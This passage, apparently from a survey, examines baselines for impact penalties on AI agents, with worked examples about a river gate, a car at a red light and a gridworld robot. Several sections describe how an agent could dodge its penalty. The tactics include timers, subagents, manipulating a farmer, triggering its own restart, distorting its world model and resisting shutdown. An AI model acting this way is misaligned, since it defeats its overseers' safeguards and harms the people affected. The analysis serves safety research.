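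Both versions assume that the agent does nothing after its action, which can make a sensible plan look dangerous. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent that jumps. The rollout includes the jump but leaves out what the agent would have done to land safely. The paper suggests predicting the future under the agent's current policy instead. *(In)action rollouts*, a post on the same method, also notes that the rollout policy does not have to be the no-op.

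### The red light and the open door

Rollouts ensure that the agent incurs a penalty for a delayed effect when it sets that effect in motion. They don't ensure that it has any reason to stop the effect afterwards. Vika demonstrates this with a car that earns a reward for driving from point A to point B along a straight road. Once the car is moving, it keeps a constant speed unless the agent intervenes, so the no-op means driving on. The states are:

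- s<sub>0</sub>: the car is standing at A.
- s<sub>1</sub>: the agent has accelerated, and ahead are a red light and a pedestrian crossing the road.
- s<sub>2</sub>: the agent has done nothing, and the car has run the light and hit the pedestrian.
- s<sub>3</sub>: the car has carried on to B.
- s<sub>4</sub>: the agent has instead braked in s<sub>1</sub>, and the car is waiting at the light.
- s<sub>5</sub>: the agent has accelerated again.

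Suppose a collision counts as a deviation of 10, reaching B earns 20 points, and β is 1, and ignore discounting and the car's position. When the agent accelerates in s<sub>0</sub>, the rollout from s<sub>1</sub> contains a collision, but the rollout from the baseline doesn't, because the car is still standing at A in the baseline. The agent therefore incurs a penalty of 10.

In s<sub>1</sub>, the stepwise baseline is the collision that follows if the agent does nothing now. If the agent drives on, its outcome matches the baseline and it incurs no further penalty. If it brakes, the collision disappears from its own rollout but stays in the baseline's. A measure that counts only losses adds no penalty for this difference, and a measure that counts every difference adds another 10.

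| Baseline | Total penalty for driving on | Total penalty for braking |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise with rollouts, losses only | 10 | 10 |
| Stepwise with rollouts, all differences | 10 | 20 |
| Inaction from the start | 20 | 0 |

Braking never reduces the penalty under the stepwise baseline, and it delays the reward, so the agent runs the light. Under the inaction baseline, the car would still be at A and the pedestrian unhurt, so the agent incurs a penalty of 10 in s<sub>2</sub> and another 10 in s<sub>3</sub> if it drives on, and no penalty if it brakes.

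The stepwise baseline also goes wrong when the reward is small. If reaching B earned only 5 points, the penalty for the predicted collision would outweigh the reward and the agent would never set off, even though it could make the trip safely by braking once.

In the comments on Vika's post, Stuart Armstrong said the example showed that the stepwise penalty is inconsistent over time, a point he argued in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*. He also thought the example showed that a measure must distinguish a dead pedestrian from a pigeon that flies off the road. Vika replied that the deviation measure should handle that difference, since hitting a pedestrian eliminates more options than startling a pigeon. The baseline's separate purpose is to give the agent a reason to undo delayed effects of any size.

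Krakovna and colleagues model a household version of the problem with six states. An agent has to open the door of its house to go to a shop, and the wind will then knock over a vase inside unless the agent closes the door behind it. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Once the agent is outside, the baseline is that the door stays open and the vase breaks. With the inaction baseline, the agent would still be at home with the vase intact, so it has a reason to close the door.

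### Effects that belong to the task and effects that are only means

Braking at the light, closing the door and putting a rescued vase back on the belt to break are all forms of offsetting. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for all three, so the agent leaves the rescued vase alone but doesn't brake or close the door either. There is a tradeoff between penalising delayed effects properly and avoiding harmful offsetting.

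Vika distinguishes the cases by whether the effect is part of the task. The agent takes the vase off the belt to keep it intact, so it shouldn't undo that effect. Opening the door is only a means of getting to the shop, so the agent should close it afterwards.

Filling the pond on farm B can have both kinds of effect. Suppose the farmer asks for 6 units of water, and the AI has to open a sluice to deliver them. If the sluice stays open, A's lower field will flood overnight. Had the AI done nothing, the pond would be less full and the sluice would be closed. The AI therefore has a reason to drain the pond as well as close the sluice under the inaction baseline, but no reason to do either under the stepwise baseline with rollouts.

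Suppose the farmer had instead asked the AI to empty a channel for an hour's repairs, and the pond was just somewhere to put the water. Afterwards the AI should drain the pond back into the channel. The states, actions and no-op can all be the same as before, so any baseline computed from these alone will also be the same, even though the right behaviour is different. A baseline therefore can't separate good offsetting from bad unless it or the reward includes some information about the task.

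### Three proposed repairs

The fix that Vika favours uses the inaction baseline, but the designer rewards the agent in every state where the task stays done, rather than once for completing it. In the vase example, the agent gets 1 point at each step while the vase is whole and 0 otherwise.

In the pond example, with β = 1, the total penalty is still 18 if the AI leaves the water there and 6 if it drains the pond on day 2. With a single reward of 20 on delivery, the AI nets 2 by leaving the water and 14 by draining it. With a reward of 10 for each day the water is there, it nets 12 by leaving it and 4 by draining it. The AI still has a reason to close the sluice, because a flooded field earns no reward.

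Krakovna explained the reasoning in an interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP (2021). The reward should specify what to do and the impact penalty what not to do, and keeping the vase whole is part of what to do. The original reward also had another flaw. In the first version of the vase environment, the agent repeatedly took the vase off the belt and put it back to collect the reward again. The researchers stopped this by arranging the belt so that the agent could never catch up with a vase it had put back.

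Filan doubted that designers could specify larger tasks this way. The point of curing cancer is that people will live longer and do things they otherwise couldn't. A reward for every state in which the cure exists doesn't cover these benefits, so the AI might have a reason to produce a cure that no one can use. Krakovna agreed that it would be hard to list all the good consequences of a task and was unsure whether it was feasible.

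If the designer can't change the reward, Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward. After the AI delivers the water and collects its reward, the new baseline is a pond that contains that water and whose level then falls with the drought, so draining the pond would count as a new deviation. This assumes that rewards are rare and come only for completing the task, since a small reward for partial progress would restart the baseline too early.

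The restart also needs rollouts. Without them, an agent could reach the shop, collect its reward and restart the baseline before the wind had knocked over the vase. With a rollout when it collects the reward, the agent incurs a penalty if it has left the door open, so it has a reason to close the door on the way. But the red-light problem comes back for any effect that the agent can undo only after the reward. Filan had earlier given the example of an AI that builds a nuclear power plant, which then pollutes. If the AI gets its reward when the plant is finished, it incurs the penalty for the predicted pollution then, and cleaning up later doesn't reduce it. On AXRP, Krakovna called the restart "a bit hacky".

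The third proposal is to make one comparison at the start. The designer predicts what will happen under the agent's whole policy and what would happen if the agent did nothing, then penalises the difference. For the car, a policy of accelerating, braking and driving on involves no collision, so it incurs no penalty for one. The comparison includes the agent's later actions, so it also avoids the problem of the jump without a landing.

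Vika proposed this partly because standard reinforcement learning assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action, whereas the inaction baseline also depends on the time since the start. A single penalty at the start avoids that problem. To compute it, the designer could pick a random number N, simulate both policies for N steps and compare the resulting states. However, this requires a model of everything the agent might do, while inaction rollouts require only a model of what follows a no-op. The single penalty also keeps the incentive for harmful offsetting. If N falls after day 2, delivering the water and then draining it ends closer to the inaction baseline than leaving the water in place.

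### Objections to rewarding the finished state

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to the first repair. One is that a reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough to outweigh the penalty for later side effects. Suppose water from the pond seeps into a neighbour's cellar and adds 3 to the deviation each day. With a reward of 10 points a day, the AI still gains 1 point a day by keeping the pond full. The penalty still has some effect, because the AI would avoid flooding the cellar if it could also keep the pond full. But if it can't do both, it will keep the pond full and let the cellar flood.

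They also point out that many tasks have no finished state. For example, an AI that runs the river gate all season earns its reward a little at a time. Restarting the baseline doesn't help here, because if a reward arrives at every step, the baseline restarts at every step and becomes the stepwise baseline again.

The remaining objection is that the repair gives the agent a new reason to resist shutdown, which is one of the behaviours that impact penalties are supposed to discourage. An agent that gets a single reward for delivering the water has no further reward to lose if someone then switches it off. If it instead gets 1 point per step for as long as the water is there, and the discount factor is 0.996, it has up to 250 points to lose. This objection doesn't apply to restarting the baseline or to a single comparison at the start, because both can keep the one-time reward.

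Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. If the task is to reach a goal state, the consequences of completing it are the events that follow from that state in the graph. A baseline could stop the agent from interfering with those events and let it offset everything else. In the shopping example, the vase breaks because the door is open, not because the agent is at the shop, so the agent could close the door.

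The power plant is a harder case for this rule. The pollution follows from having a working plant, which is the goal, so the rule would keep the agent from cleaning it up. Krakovna said on AXRP that telling the wanted consequences of a task from the unwanted ones might require information about human preferences.

### Later answers

Since then, researchers have proposed several other ways to treat offsetting. *All's Well That Ends Well* (2022) penalises only the agent's final impact. Naiff and Goel give the penalty at each step as γ · d<sub>t+1</sub> − d<sub>t</sub>, where d<sub>t</sub> is the distance from the baseline at time t. In the discounted sum, the intermediate distances cancel, leaving only γ<sup>T</sup> · d<sub>T</sub>, the discounted distance at the final step T. An agent that opens a door incurs a penalty, which is cancelled when it closes the door.

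This handles temporary means well, but it also cancels the penalty if the agent undoes its task. Ignoring discounting, the AI incurs a total penalty of 6 if it leaves the water in the pond and 0 if it drains the pond. If its only reward comes on delivery, it still has a reason to drain the pond.

Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent chooses a policy for a limited period and compares it with doing nothing over the same period. They argue that short-term offsetting is often what people want, such as closing a door after carrying in the groceries. Undoing an old change is more dangerous because other people may have made decisions that depend on it. For example, a farmer may have planted a crop that relies on the fuller pond. The time limit therefore reduces the damage from bad offsetting, but it doesn't distinguish bad offsetting from good. An agent could still put the vase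 back on the belt within the period, and the comparison would leave out any effects that appear after the period ends.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, start from the agent's uncertainty about what people want. At each step there is a probability p that the designer reveals the true objective. Until then, the agent should do well on average across the possible objectives and stay able to pursue whichever one turns out to be true. They prove that an agent does this if it maximises, with suitable discounting, the following reward at each step i:

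R̄(s<sub>i</sub>) − (p / (1 − p)) · E[V<sub>R</sub>(s<sub>i</sub><sup>∅</sup>) − V<sub>R</sub>(s<sub>i</sub>)]

R̄ is the average reward over the possible objectives, and V<sub>R</sub>(s<sub>i</sub>) is the most the agent could achieve from its current state under objective R. The state s<sub>i</sub><sup>∅</sup> is where a baseline policy, run from the start, would have led by the same time. The baseline value is the same whatever the agent does, so it lowers every policy's score equally and can't change which policy is best, even though the expression looks like an impact penalty with an inaction baseline. The proof works for any baseline policy.

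In this framework, whether the agent undoes an effect depends on the objectives it considers possible. It would leave the water in the pond if most of them valued a full pond enough, and close the sluice if most valued a dry field enough. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities of these objectives are also hard to specify. They describe the choice of baseline in existing penalties as "more of an art than a science" and have not derived any of those penalties from their framework.

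## How an agent can alter its own baseline

The baseline in Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli's framework stays the same whatever the agent does, but the stepwise inaction baseline starts from the current state of the world. The agent's earlier actions helped produce that state, so they affect the baseline for its later actions. Farm A could shift a baseline by winding the gate open before the season, and an AI that acts more than once can shift its own baseline in the same way.

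Suppose the AI earns 5 points for lowering the river, which it can do only by releasing water through a spillway onto farm B's orchard. A flooded orchard counts as a deviation of 8, and β is 1. The AI can open the spillway on day 1, or use day 1 to set a timer that opens it on day 2. The deviation measure covers only the orchard, and the stepwise baseline has no rollouts.

| Plan | Penalty on day 1 | Penalty on day 2 | Reward minus penalty |
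|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open the spillway on day 1 | 8 | 0 | −3 |
| Set the timer on day 1, do nothing on day 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If the AI opens the spillway directly, it receives the full penalty of 8, because the orchard would have stayed dry if the AI had done nothing. If it sets a timer on day 1 that causes the same flood on day 2, it receives no penalty on either day. On day 1, the orchard is dry with or without the timer. On day 2, the AI does nothing, and the actual state matches the baseline because the timer is already set and the orchard floods in both.

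The dropped vase went unpenalized in the same way, but in the timer example this gap also changes what the AI does. The AI would leave the orchard alone if it had no timer, because the penalty of 8 is larger than the 5 points it would gain. With a timer, it floods the orchard, and it chooses this roundabout method only because of the penalty.

### What rollouts catch

Inaction rollouts usually close this gap. Let F be the damage at the end of the season if the AI does nothing from now on. If rollouts run to the end of the season, the penalty for an action is the difference between F after the action and F after a no-op. F after a no-op is the same as F before the step, because a no-op followed by more no-ops is just doing nothing. Each penalty is therefore the change in F over that step. Setting the timer raises F from 0 to 8, so the AI incurs a penalty of 8 on day 1. If the AI instead raises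 F from 0 to 8 over several steps, the penalties still add up to at least 8.

The calculation assumes that the predictions are accurate and reach far enough ahead, that the measure registers the damage, and that the rollouts consist of no-ops. Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) shows how an agent can get around rollouts that follow some other policy.

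In the gate example, suppose the designers think an idle AI is unsafe, so they predict the future under a routine in which the AI inspects the gate every morning. They still use the no-op for the baseline step. The AI sets the timer to open the spillway on the first morning without an inspection. The predictions after setting the timer and after the no-op both include an inspection every morning, so neither contains a flood, and the AI receives no penalty for setting the timer. The next day the AI does nothing, which matches the no-op, and the orchard floods without any penalty. This fails if the designers use the same policy for the baseline step and the rollout, or if they predict the future under the policy the AI actually follows, as Lindner and colleagues suggested for the agent that jumps.

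A person can serve the same purpose as the timer. The AI could tell farmer A that the river is about to burst its banks, and A would open the spillway. Alex Turner's *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* starts from the opposite worry, that an agent held responsible for everything will restrain other people to keep its own penalty low. Turner's formula therefore leaves out what people decide to do in response to the agent. If the agent pushes a vase to the left and someone then chooses to break it, the agent incurs no penalty for the breakage. But Turner saw that this lets an agent avoid penalties by getting people to do what it would be penalized for doing itself, and found no way to distinguish manipulation from ordinary influence without a value judgement. A commenter pointed out that the inaction baseline discourages manipulation, because the agent is penalized for changes in people's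 behaviour, but that it can bring back offsetting.

### Plans the agent would not keep

An agent can't move the starting-state or inaction baseline by making an effect happen by default, because neither baseline depends on what the agent has done since the start. In his post on the dynamic inconsistency of these two baselines, Armstrong objects that an agent using either one would later choose differently from what it had planned.

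The baseline can change when a restart resets the starting state. Suppose an AI takes 6 units of water from a full pond on day 1 to flush a channel, and plans to return them on day 2. Under either baseline, the pond should be full, so the AI has a reason to return the water. Overnight, an engineer restarts the AI and its records begin again. The half-empty pond is now the starting state, and returning the water would count as a deviation of 6, so the restarted AI abandons the plan. An AI that remembers the original start would still return the water, but one that can cause its own restart can stop its past damage from being counted.

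The other way doesn't need a restart. In Armstrong's example, a robot moves around a grid and earns its reward at a blue button. The penalty counts any gain over the baseline in the robot's ability to press a red button. Nothing in the grid changes unless the robot acts, so the starting-state and inaction baselines are the same. The robot begins eight squares from the red button. With γ = 0.9, its ability to press that button is worth 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or about 0.43. A short corridor to the blue button passes right beside the red one, where that ability is worth 0.9, so the robot is penalized there even if it walks straight past. A long corridor avoids the penalty because it never comes closer than eight squares to the red button.

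Suppose the short route earns 10 points but incurs 5 points in penalties, while the long route earns 7 points with no penalty. The robot takes the long route. But if it could first jam its own steering so that it can't turn while moving, it would never gain the ability to reach the red button, and the short route would incur no penalty. The robot would give up as many as 3 points to jam its steering. At the start, it wants its later self to go straight on, but without the jam that later self would turn into the long corridor. With an ordinary reward, an agent planning alone never gains by removing its own options, but this robot does because the penalty depends on what it could do as well as on what it does.

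The inconsistency Armstrong saw in the red-light example also gives an agent with the stepwise baseline a reason to bind itself. If the agent could fit an automatic brake before setting off, the rollout would contain no collision, so it would give up as many as 10 points for the brake to avoid the penalty of 10. This incentive can make the agent safer, as the brake does, or only reduce its penalty, as jamming the steering does.

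### Handing the work to another agent

In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong makes a companion argument about the stepwise baseline, replacing the timer with a subagent, another agent that the first one builds or sets in motion. The original agent can then take the no-op forever. Its actual state always matches its stepwise baseline, so without rollouts the penalty stays at zero whatever the subagent does and whichever deviation measure the designer chose. Only the steps before the subagent starts can incur a penalty. In the grid, the robot can avoid even that by programming the subagent to stay still for two turns and then act freely. The route to the red button is as short as before, so the robot's own ability hasn't changed.

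Inaction rollouts turn this into something close to an inaction baseline that begins when the agent builds the subagent. Whether the subagent then gives the agent an advantage depends on the deviation measure. If the measure tracks features of the world, such as air pressure or share prices, the subagent gives no advantage, because a change in price counts the same whoever caused it. Attainable utility and relative reachability instead track what "this agent" could do. Armstrong calls such measures indexical, like the words "I" and "here", whose meaning depends on who uses them and where.

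For indexical measures, the result differs between gains and losses of ability. Suppose the robot stays at its starting square and sends a helper down the short corridor. When the helper stands beside the red button, the pair could press it in one move. But the penalty measures only how well the robot itself could press it, and the robot is still eight squares away, so the penalty is zero. The robot avoids the penalty only if it can't direct the helper. If the helper would obey a shout of "go south", the robot would have gained the ability to press the button.

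Now suppose the penalty counts losses. If the robot takes off its own legs and gives them to an independent helper, it can no longer reach the red button, and its ability falls from 0.43 to 0. It avoids the penalty only if the helper will press the button on command, in which case the robot keeps the ability, as the penalty was meant to ensure. A robot and its helper can together do at least as much as the robot alone, so a minimum on the robot's ability is also a minimum on the pair's, but the pair can exceed a maximum set on the robot alone.

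Attainable utility counts both gains and losses, so the agent has to satisfy both conditions. Armstrong compares this with keeping little cash in your pocket while carrying a bank card. The robot could build a helper that obeys orders to press the red button but always takes eight turns to reach it. The robot's measured ability then stays at 0.43, however capable the helper becomes in other ways.

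The robot is still penalized if the helper moves to press the red button itself, because the robot could then achieve that goal just by waiting, which raises its measured ability. But a rule against being able to do something has become a weaker rule against actually doing it. This is a serious loss for attainable utility. In the comments on Vika's post, Turner says impact measures have two purposes, stopping catastrophic power-seeking and avoiding undesirable side effects, and that the second is a lost cause without the first if the agent is superhuman. Relative reachability is less affected because it usually counts only lost options. But Naiff and Goel add that a powerful enough agent can cause great damage and still keep its options open, so gaining power weakens that penalty too.

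Armstrong found these cases by reasoning about small grids, not by training agents. With many auxiliary goals, a subagent would have to satisfy many conditions at once. He argues that a capable agent could probably manage this, since he found solutions by hand. The agent also only needs a lower penalty than it would get from any other way of doing something useful, not a penalty of zero.

### Proposed fixes

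The obvious remedy is to count the subagent's abilities as the agent's own, but this requires a definition of a subagent. Armstrong considers a boulder that the robot sets rolling past the red button. It makes little sense to ask what would happen if the boulder "decided" to turn south. The same is largely true of a simple helper with a fixed program, because its program determines its path as surely as momentum determines the boulder's.

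A commenter on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* proposed choosing better auxiliary goals instead of defining a subagent. In the grid, the helper escapes the penalty partly because the auxiliary reward counts only the robot's own presses of the red button. The designer could add a reward for the world being in any state other than the one before the subagent existed. Only the rollout with a subagent would then receive this reward, so creating the subagent would incur a penalty. Armstrong replied that this still requires a general way to identify subagents, a problem he suspects has no solution. The commenter disagreed, arguing that the designer needs to recognise only the state before the subagent's creation.

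The commenter seems right about that, but Armstrong's other objection is harder to answer. A penalty for creating a subagent deters the agent only if it exceeds the penalty for doing the task another way. A reward for any change at all would also cover many harmless changes, and an agent has to make some of these to do anything useful.

Another suggestion, from the comments on Armstrong's longer post, is to drop the comparison with the no-op and penalise the attainable value itself. This would count a subagent's help, but the formula doesn't distinguish subagents from people, so it would also count people's help and give the agent a reason to stop anyone nearby from becoming good at the same goal. Nayebi separately requires that any successors an agent creates also accept correction, but postpones this requirement to settings with several rounds because his basic model has only one.

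The clearest protection against an agent altering its own baseline is to compare the state of the world directly with an inaction baseline. But the designer then has to list the features that matter, and the agent may still undo useful work to return to the baseline.

### The agent's own model supplies the baseline

So far, the AI has known the baseline states exactly. On a real river, it has to estimate them, and Naiff and Goel point out that it uses the same imperfect model of the world to estimate both the baseline and the deviation from it. An error in the model can therefore make an action look harmless even if the AI never touches the gate in advance.

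Suppose the AI's model gives the orchard a 75% chance of flooding anyway. The expected deviation in the baseline world is then 6, so the penalty for opening the spillway is 2 instead of 8, and the AI gains 3 points by opening it. If the true chance is zero, the AI causes the whole flood but is penalized for only a quarter of it.

Naiff and Goel argue that an agent has an incentive to distort its model in this way. They compare this with reward tampering, where an agent interferes with its own reward signal, but consider the incentive to distort the model stronger because a false baseline also helps the agent achieve things in the real world, such as lowering the river in this example. Whether the agent would act on the incentive depends on how it judges its plans. If it uses its present, accurate model to judge a future in which it believes something false, it can predict that the orchard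 will flood and that it will have caused the flood. If it cares only about the penalty it will eventually register, adopting the false belief works as well as keeping the orchard dry.

The bias could also arise without any such plan. If designers train the model and the policy together to maximise reward minus penalty, errors that make harmful actions look inevitable raise the score, and training may reinforce them. Designers can guard against this by training the model separately, and only to predict accurately. But data can't fully test a baseline in which the agent has done nothing since the start, because no one observes that world. Engineers can test a one-step baseline more easily by sometimes having the AI do nothing and comparing the result with the model's prediction. In 2023, Naiff and Goel found little research on these problems, although they considered them as important as the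 choice of baseline.

### How exposed each baseline is

| Way of lowering the penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making an effect happen by default | Fails | Fails | Works without rollouts |
| Restarting the agent | Works | Works | Unnecessary, since every step begins a new comparison |
| Using a subagent when the penalty counts gains in ability | Works | Works | Works |
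| Using a subagent when the penalty counts losses or features of the world | Fails | Fails | Works without rollouts |
| Misjudging the baseline | Requires a false record of the past | Requires a false account of everything since the start | Requires a false prediction of one step, or of the whole rollout |

The starting-state baseline is the hardest for an agent to alter, because a stored record is enough to hold it constant. The inaction baseline is just as hard to alter through actions, but it depends on a growing chain of predictions that no one can check. The stepwise baseline is the easiest to alter, because it adapts to a changing world by taking the present state as given, including whatever the agent has done to it. Accurate inaction rollouts fix this mainly by making it behave more like the inaction baseline. This ranking is nearly the reverse of the one from the gridworld tests.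 Krakovna said on AXRP that she no longer thought the stepwise baseline was a good choice, but didn't have a good answer for what should replace it.

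## When doing nothing is unsafe or undefined

The inaction and stepwise inaction baselines both depend on a no-op. In most gridworlds the no-op is harmless because a robot can stand still indefinitely, but a car on a winding road leaves the road within seconds if its controller sends no commands. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the stepwise baseline is then a crash at every moment of the drive, so the agent incurs no penalty for anything that a crash would also have caused, such as spilling coffee in the car.

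Suppose a wrecked car counts as a deviation of 10 and spilled coffee as a deviation of 1.

| What the car does | No-op baseline, losses only | No-op baseline, all differences | Baseline that follows the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on, coffee intact | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Drives on, coffee spilled | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 | 11 |

In the no-op baseline, the car crashes and the coffee spills. A measure that counts only losses relative to that baseline therefore gives the agent no reason to protect the coffee. A measure that counts every difference gives the agent a reason to spill the coffee, because that makes the outcome slightly more like the wreck, and a stronger reason to crash the car.

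Starting the comparison earlier can help. If the car was parked when the agent took charge, it stays parked under the inaction baseline. But Lindner and colleagues note that an agent may take over from a human driver while the car is moving, and then the car crashes under this baseline too. The AI at the river gate would have the same problem if the farmers handed it the controls during a flood.

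### When every action changes everything

Even a safe no-op can make a poor baseline. Any action moves some particles, and in a chaotic system such as the weather, these tiny differences grow until the world differs from the baseline in countless ways that nobody cares about. Armstrong and Levinstein call this the fundamental challenge of the low-impact approach. A penalty that counts all these differences gives the agent what Lindner and colleagues call an inaction incentive.

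For example, suppose the AI can earn 20 points by watering a field carefully, or 22 by doing it carelessly, which kills some fish and adds 5 to the deviation. The AI prefers the careful plan if the penalty weight β is above 0.4. Now suppose that moving the gate at all also changes next month's weather, which adds 100 to the deviation under either plan. The careful plan then beats doing nothing only if β is below 0.2, and the careless plan only if β is below about 0.21. The AI therefore waters carelessly and kills the fish when β is below about 0.21 and does nothing when β is higher, so no value of β makes it water the field carefully.

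A designer might start with a very large penalty weight and reduce it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein think this is unsafe, because a million small reductions might leave the AI idle and the next might move it straight to dangerous behaviour. Lindner and colleagues add that the problem is worst when the world is sensitive to actions that most tasks require, such as moving around. If the world is sensitive only to unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, the penalty interferes much less with normal work.

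Better prediction strengthens the incentive to do nothing. A mediocre forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on a day next month whether or not the gate moves, so the rain adds nothing to the predicted impact. A perfect forecaster might know that it will rain that day if the gate moves and be sunny if it doesn't, and the whole difference counts as impact. Making the AI a worse forecaster isn't a sensible fix, because it would also get worse at foreseeing real side effects.

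Some large effects arguably shouldn't count. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because of this, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that this is low impact, since all sorts of minor events could have swung the election, so they look for changes that someone could have predicted. This works if the AI can't foresee the vote, but an AI that can is in effect choosing the winner when it chooses the breakfast, and then it's not obvious that a penalty should ignore the effect.

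A coarser description of the world removes part of the problem. Armstrong and Levinstein would describe each world w by a list V<sub>w</sub> of millions or billions of broad variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io. If X is the event that the AI is turned on, one version of their penalty is

R = max<sub>w</sub> |P(V<sub>w</sub> | X) − P(V<sub>w</sub> | ¬X)|

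This comparison leaves out the positions of individual atoms but still includes the weather. Lindner and colleagues observe that chaotic differences can still show up in coarse variables, and that an advanced AI may need to revise its own description of the world to predict well, in which case the designer would no longer control the level of detail. Leaving out the weather would hide a hurricane that the AI had caused. To distinguish a hurricane from an ordinary change in the weather, the deviation measure needs some information about which changes are bad.

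Lindner and colleagues also suggest comparing probabilities instead of individual futures, an idea they take from Armstrong and Levinstein. If rain has a 30% chance with or without the action, there is a 42% chance that two futures drawn at random differ in whether it rains, but the probabilities are identical. An action that raises the chance of a hurricane from 1% to 5% still counts as a difference of 4 percentage points.

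However, averages can hide interference. In the earlier example, a visitor has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase while the agent sits idle. An agent that always stops the visitor but breaks the vase itself 10% of the time matches the baseline probabilities exactly. Krakovna and colleagues avoided this by holding the random seed fixed, but in a chaotic world the agent's first movement would make the two futures diverge even with the same seed.

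### Idle, switched off or never deployed

Lindner and colleagues mention in a footnote that an agent taking only no-ops differs slightly from Armstrong and Levinstein's AI that nobody ever turned on, because an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings. The difference can become large once people rely on the system.

Suppose the AI has run the river gate for five years. If it sends no commands tomorrow, nobody touches the gate, because a lamp still shows that automatic control is on. If someone switches the AI off, the farmers know they have to work the gate themselves, but they do it badly, and the keeper who used to do it has retired. If nobody had ever installed the AI, the keeper would still be there.

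A study of colonoscopies provides some evidence on how switching off an AI differs from never having had it. Budzyń and colleagues measured how often doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, when working without AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that these doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the centres introduced an AI that detects possible growths, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study covered 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors, but it was not randomised, and the season or a different mix of patients could explain the fall.

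If the fall was real, the choice of baseline could determine whether the AI counts as helping. Suppose doctors using it find adenomas in 25% of examinations. That rate is 2.6 percentage points higher than if the AI were switched off today, but 3.4 points lower than if it had never been introduced. A "switched off today" baseline also makes an AI look better if it makes people dependent, because its measured benefit grows as they get worse at working without it.

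*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss of skill. The study followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of an AI detector, and recorded how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The rates for experienced doctors were 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. For inexperienced doctors, who also gained many months of practice over the study, they were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before the AI was introduced. The results of "switched off" and "never deployed" may therefore be similar in one hospital and very different in another, so a designer has to measure the difference.

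### What would have happened instead of deployment?

Armstrong and Levinstein define non-deployment precisely by sending the AI's start signal through an unstable gas. Either the signal gets through (X) or the gas blocks it (¬X). The designers can make X almost certain, since the probable consequences of ¬X don't depend on how likely ¬X is. The designers also seal the AI in a box so that people outside can't see whether it is running, and any visible difference between X and ¬X must come from its decisions.

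Blocking the AI's start signal defines when the two worlds separate, but people's reactions still determine what the baseline world looks like. Armstrong and Levinstein admit that people would probably respond to a blocked signal by trying again. The baseline world would then contain the same AI, started an hour later. If the AI did something drastic in both worlds, they might barely differ in the long run. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that designers could make the AI disregard later attempts to start it, but leave the details to other work.

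A rival system causes a similar problem. Suppose the farmers would otherwise have bought another company's controller, which gives all the water to farm A and yields (10, 0). If the baseline includes the rival, an AI that also ruins farm B counts as having no impact, while one that yields (7, 4) counts as having a large impact, although B would welcome it. If the baseline excludes the rival, it describes a world that nobody expected, and the AI is penalized for changes that would have happened anyway.

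Both options have counterparts in Armstrong and Levinstein's designs. They suggest putting a substitute in the box, such as a chatbot, that writes a message if the signal fails, so that a message doesn't reveal that the AI is on. The baseline includes the substitute's message, and the AI can minimise its impact by imitating the substitute perfectly. In another design, two AIs each supply one coordinate for aiming a laser at an approaching asteroid, and each measures its impact only in worlds where the other is off. The laser would miss in those worlds, so each AI measures little impact from supplying a correct coordinate, and together they deflect the asteroid.

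The second design excludes the other system from the baseline, but it works only while neither AI can tell that the other is on. If the AIs were robots and met, each would have to act on an assumption it could see was false, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect the robots' behaviour would become undefined. An AI that could see its rival working on the next river would face the same contradiction.

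Whether the baseline should include the rival controller seems to depend on the decision. Farmers choosing between two controllers should include the rival, because they will get it if they reject the other one. A designer setting limits on an AI has good reason to exclude it. Otherwise each company could use the other's product as its baseline, and farm B would lose all its water without either controller having any measured impact.

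### Baseline value and orthogonal value

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophic performance using a baseline value, V<sup>∅</sup>, which is the expected value of a future without the agent. Their model has a separate rule for how the world changes when nobody deploys the agent, rather than treating absence as one of the agent's actions.

Theorists more often measure an agent against the best or the worst possible outcome. Marklund and colleagues object to both. An agent can fall short of the best outcome and still do a lot of good. The worst outcome is what a capable and malicious agent would bring about, whereas the usual worry is an AI that causes a catastrophe while pursuing something else. They give the example of people who cut down a rainforest, which is a catastrophe for the animals, though deliberately torturing them would be worse.

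An agent that falls below the baseline value may only have knocked over a vase, so the definition also needs its second reference point, the orthogonal value V<sup>⊥</sup>. This is the expected value of a course of events that is statistically independent of the designer's preferences and has the simplest possible distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can specify. For η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

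V ≤ η · V<sup>⊥</sup> + (1 − η) · V<sup>∅</sup>

With η = 0 the threshold is the baseline value, and with η = 1 it is the orthogonal value.

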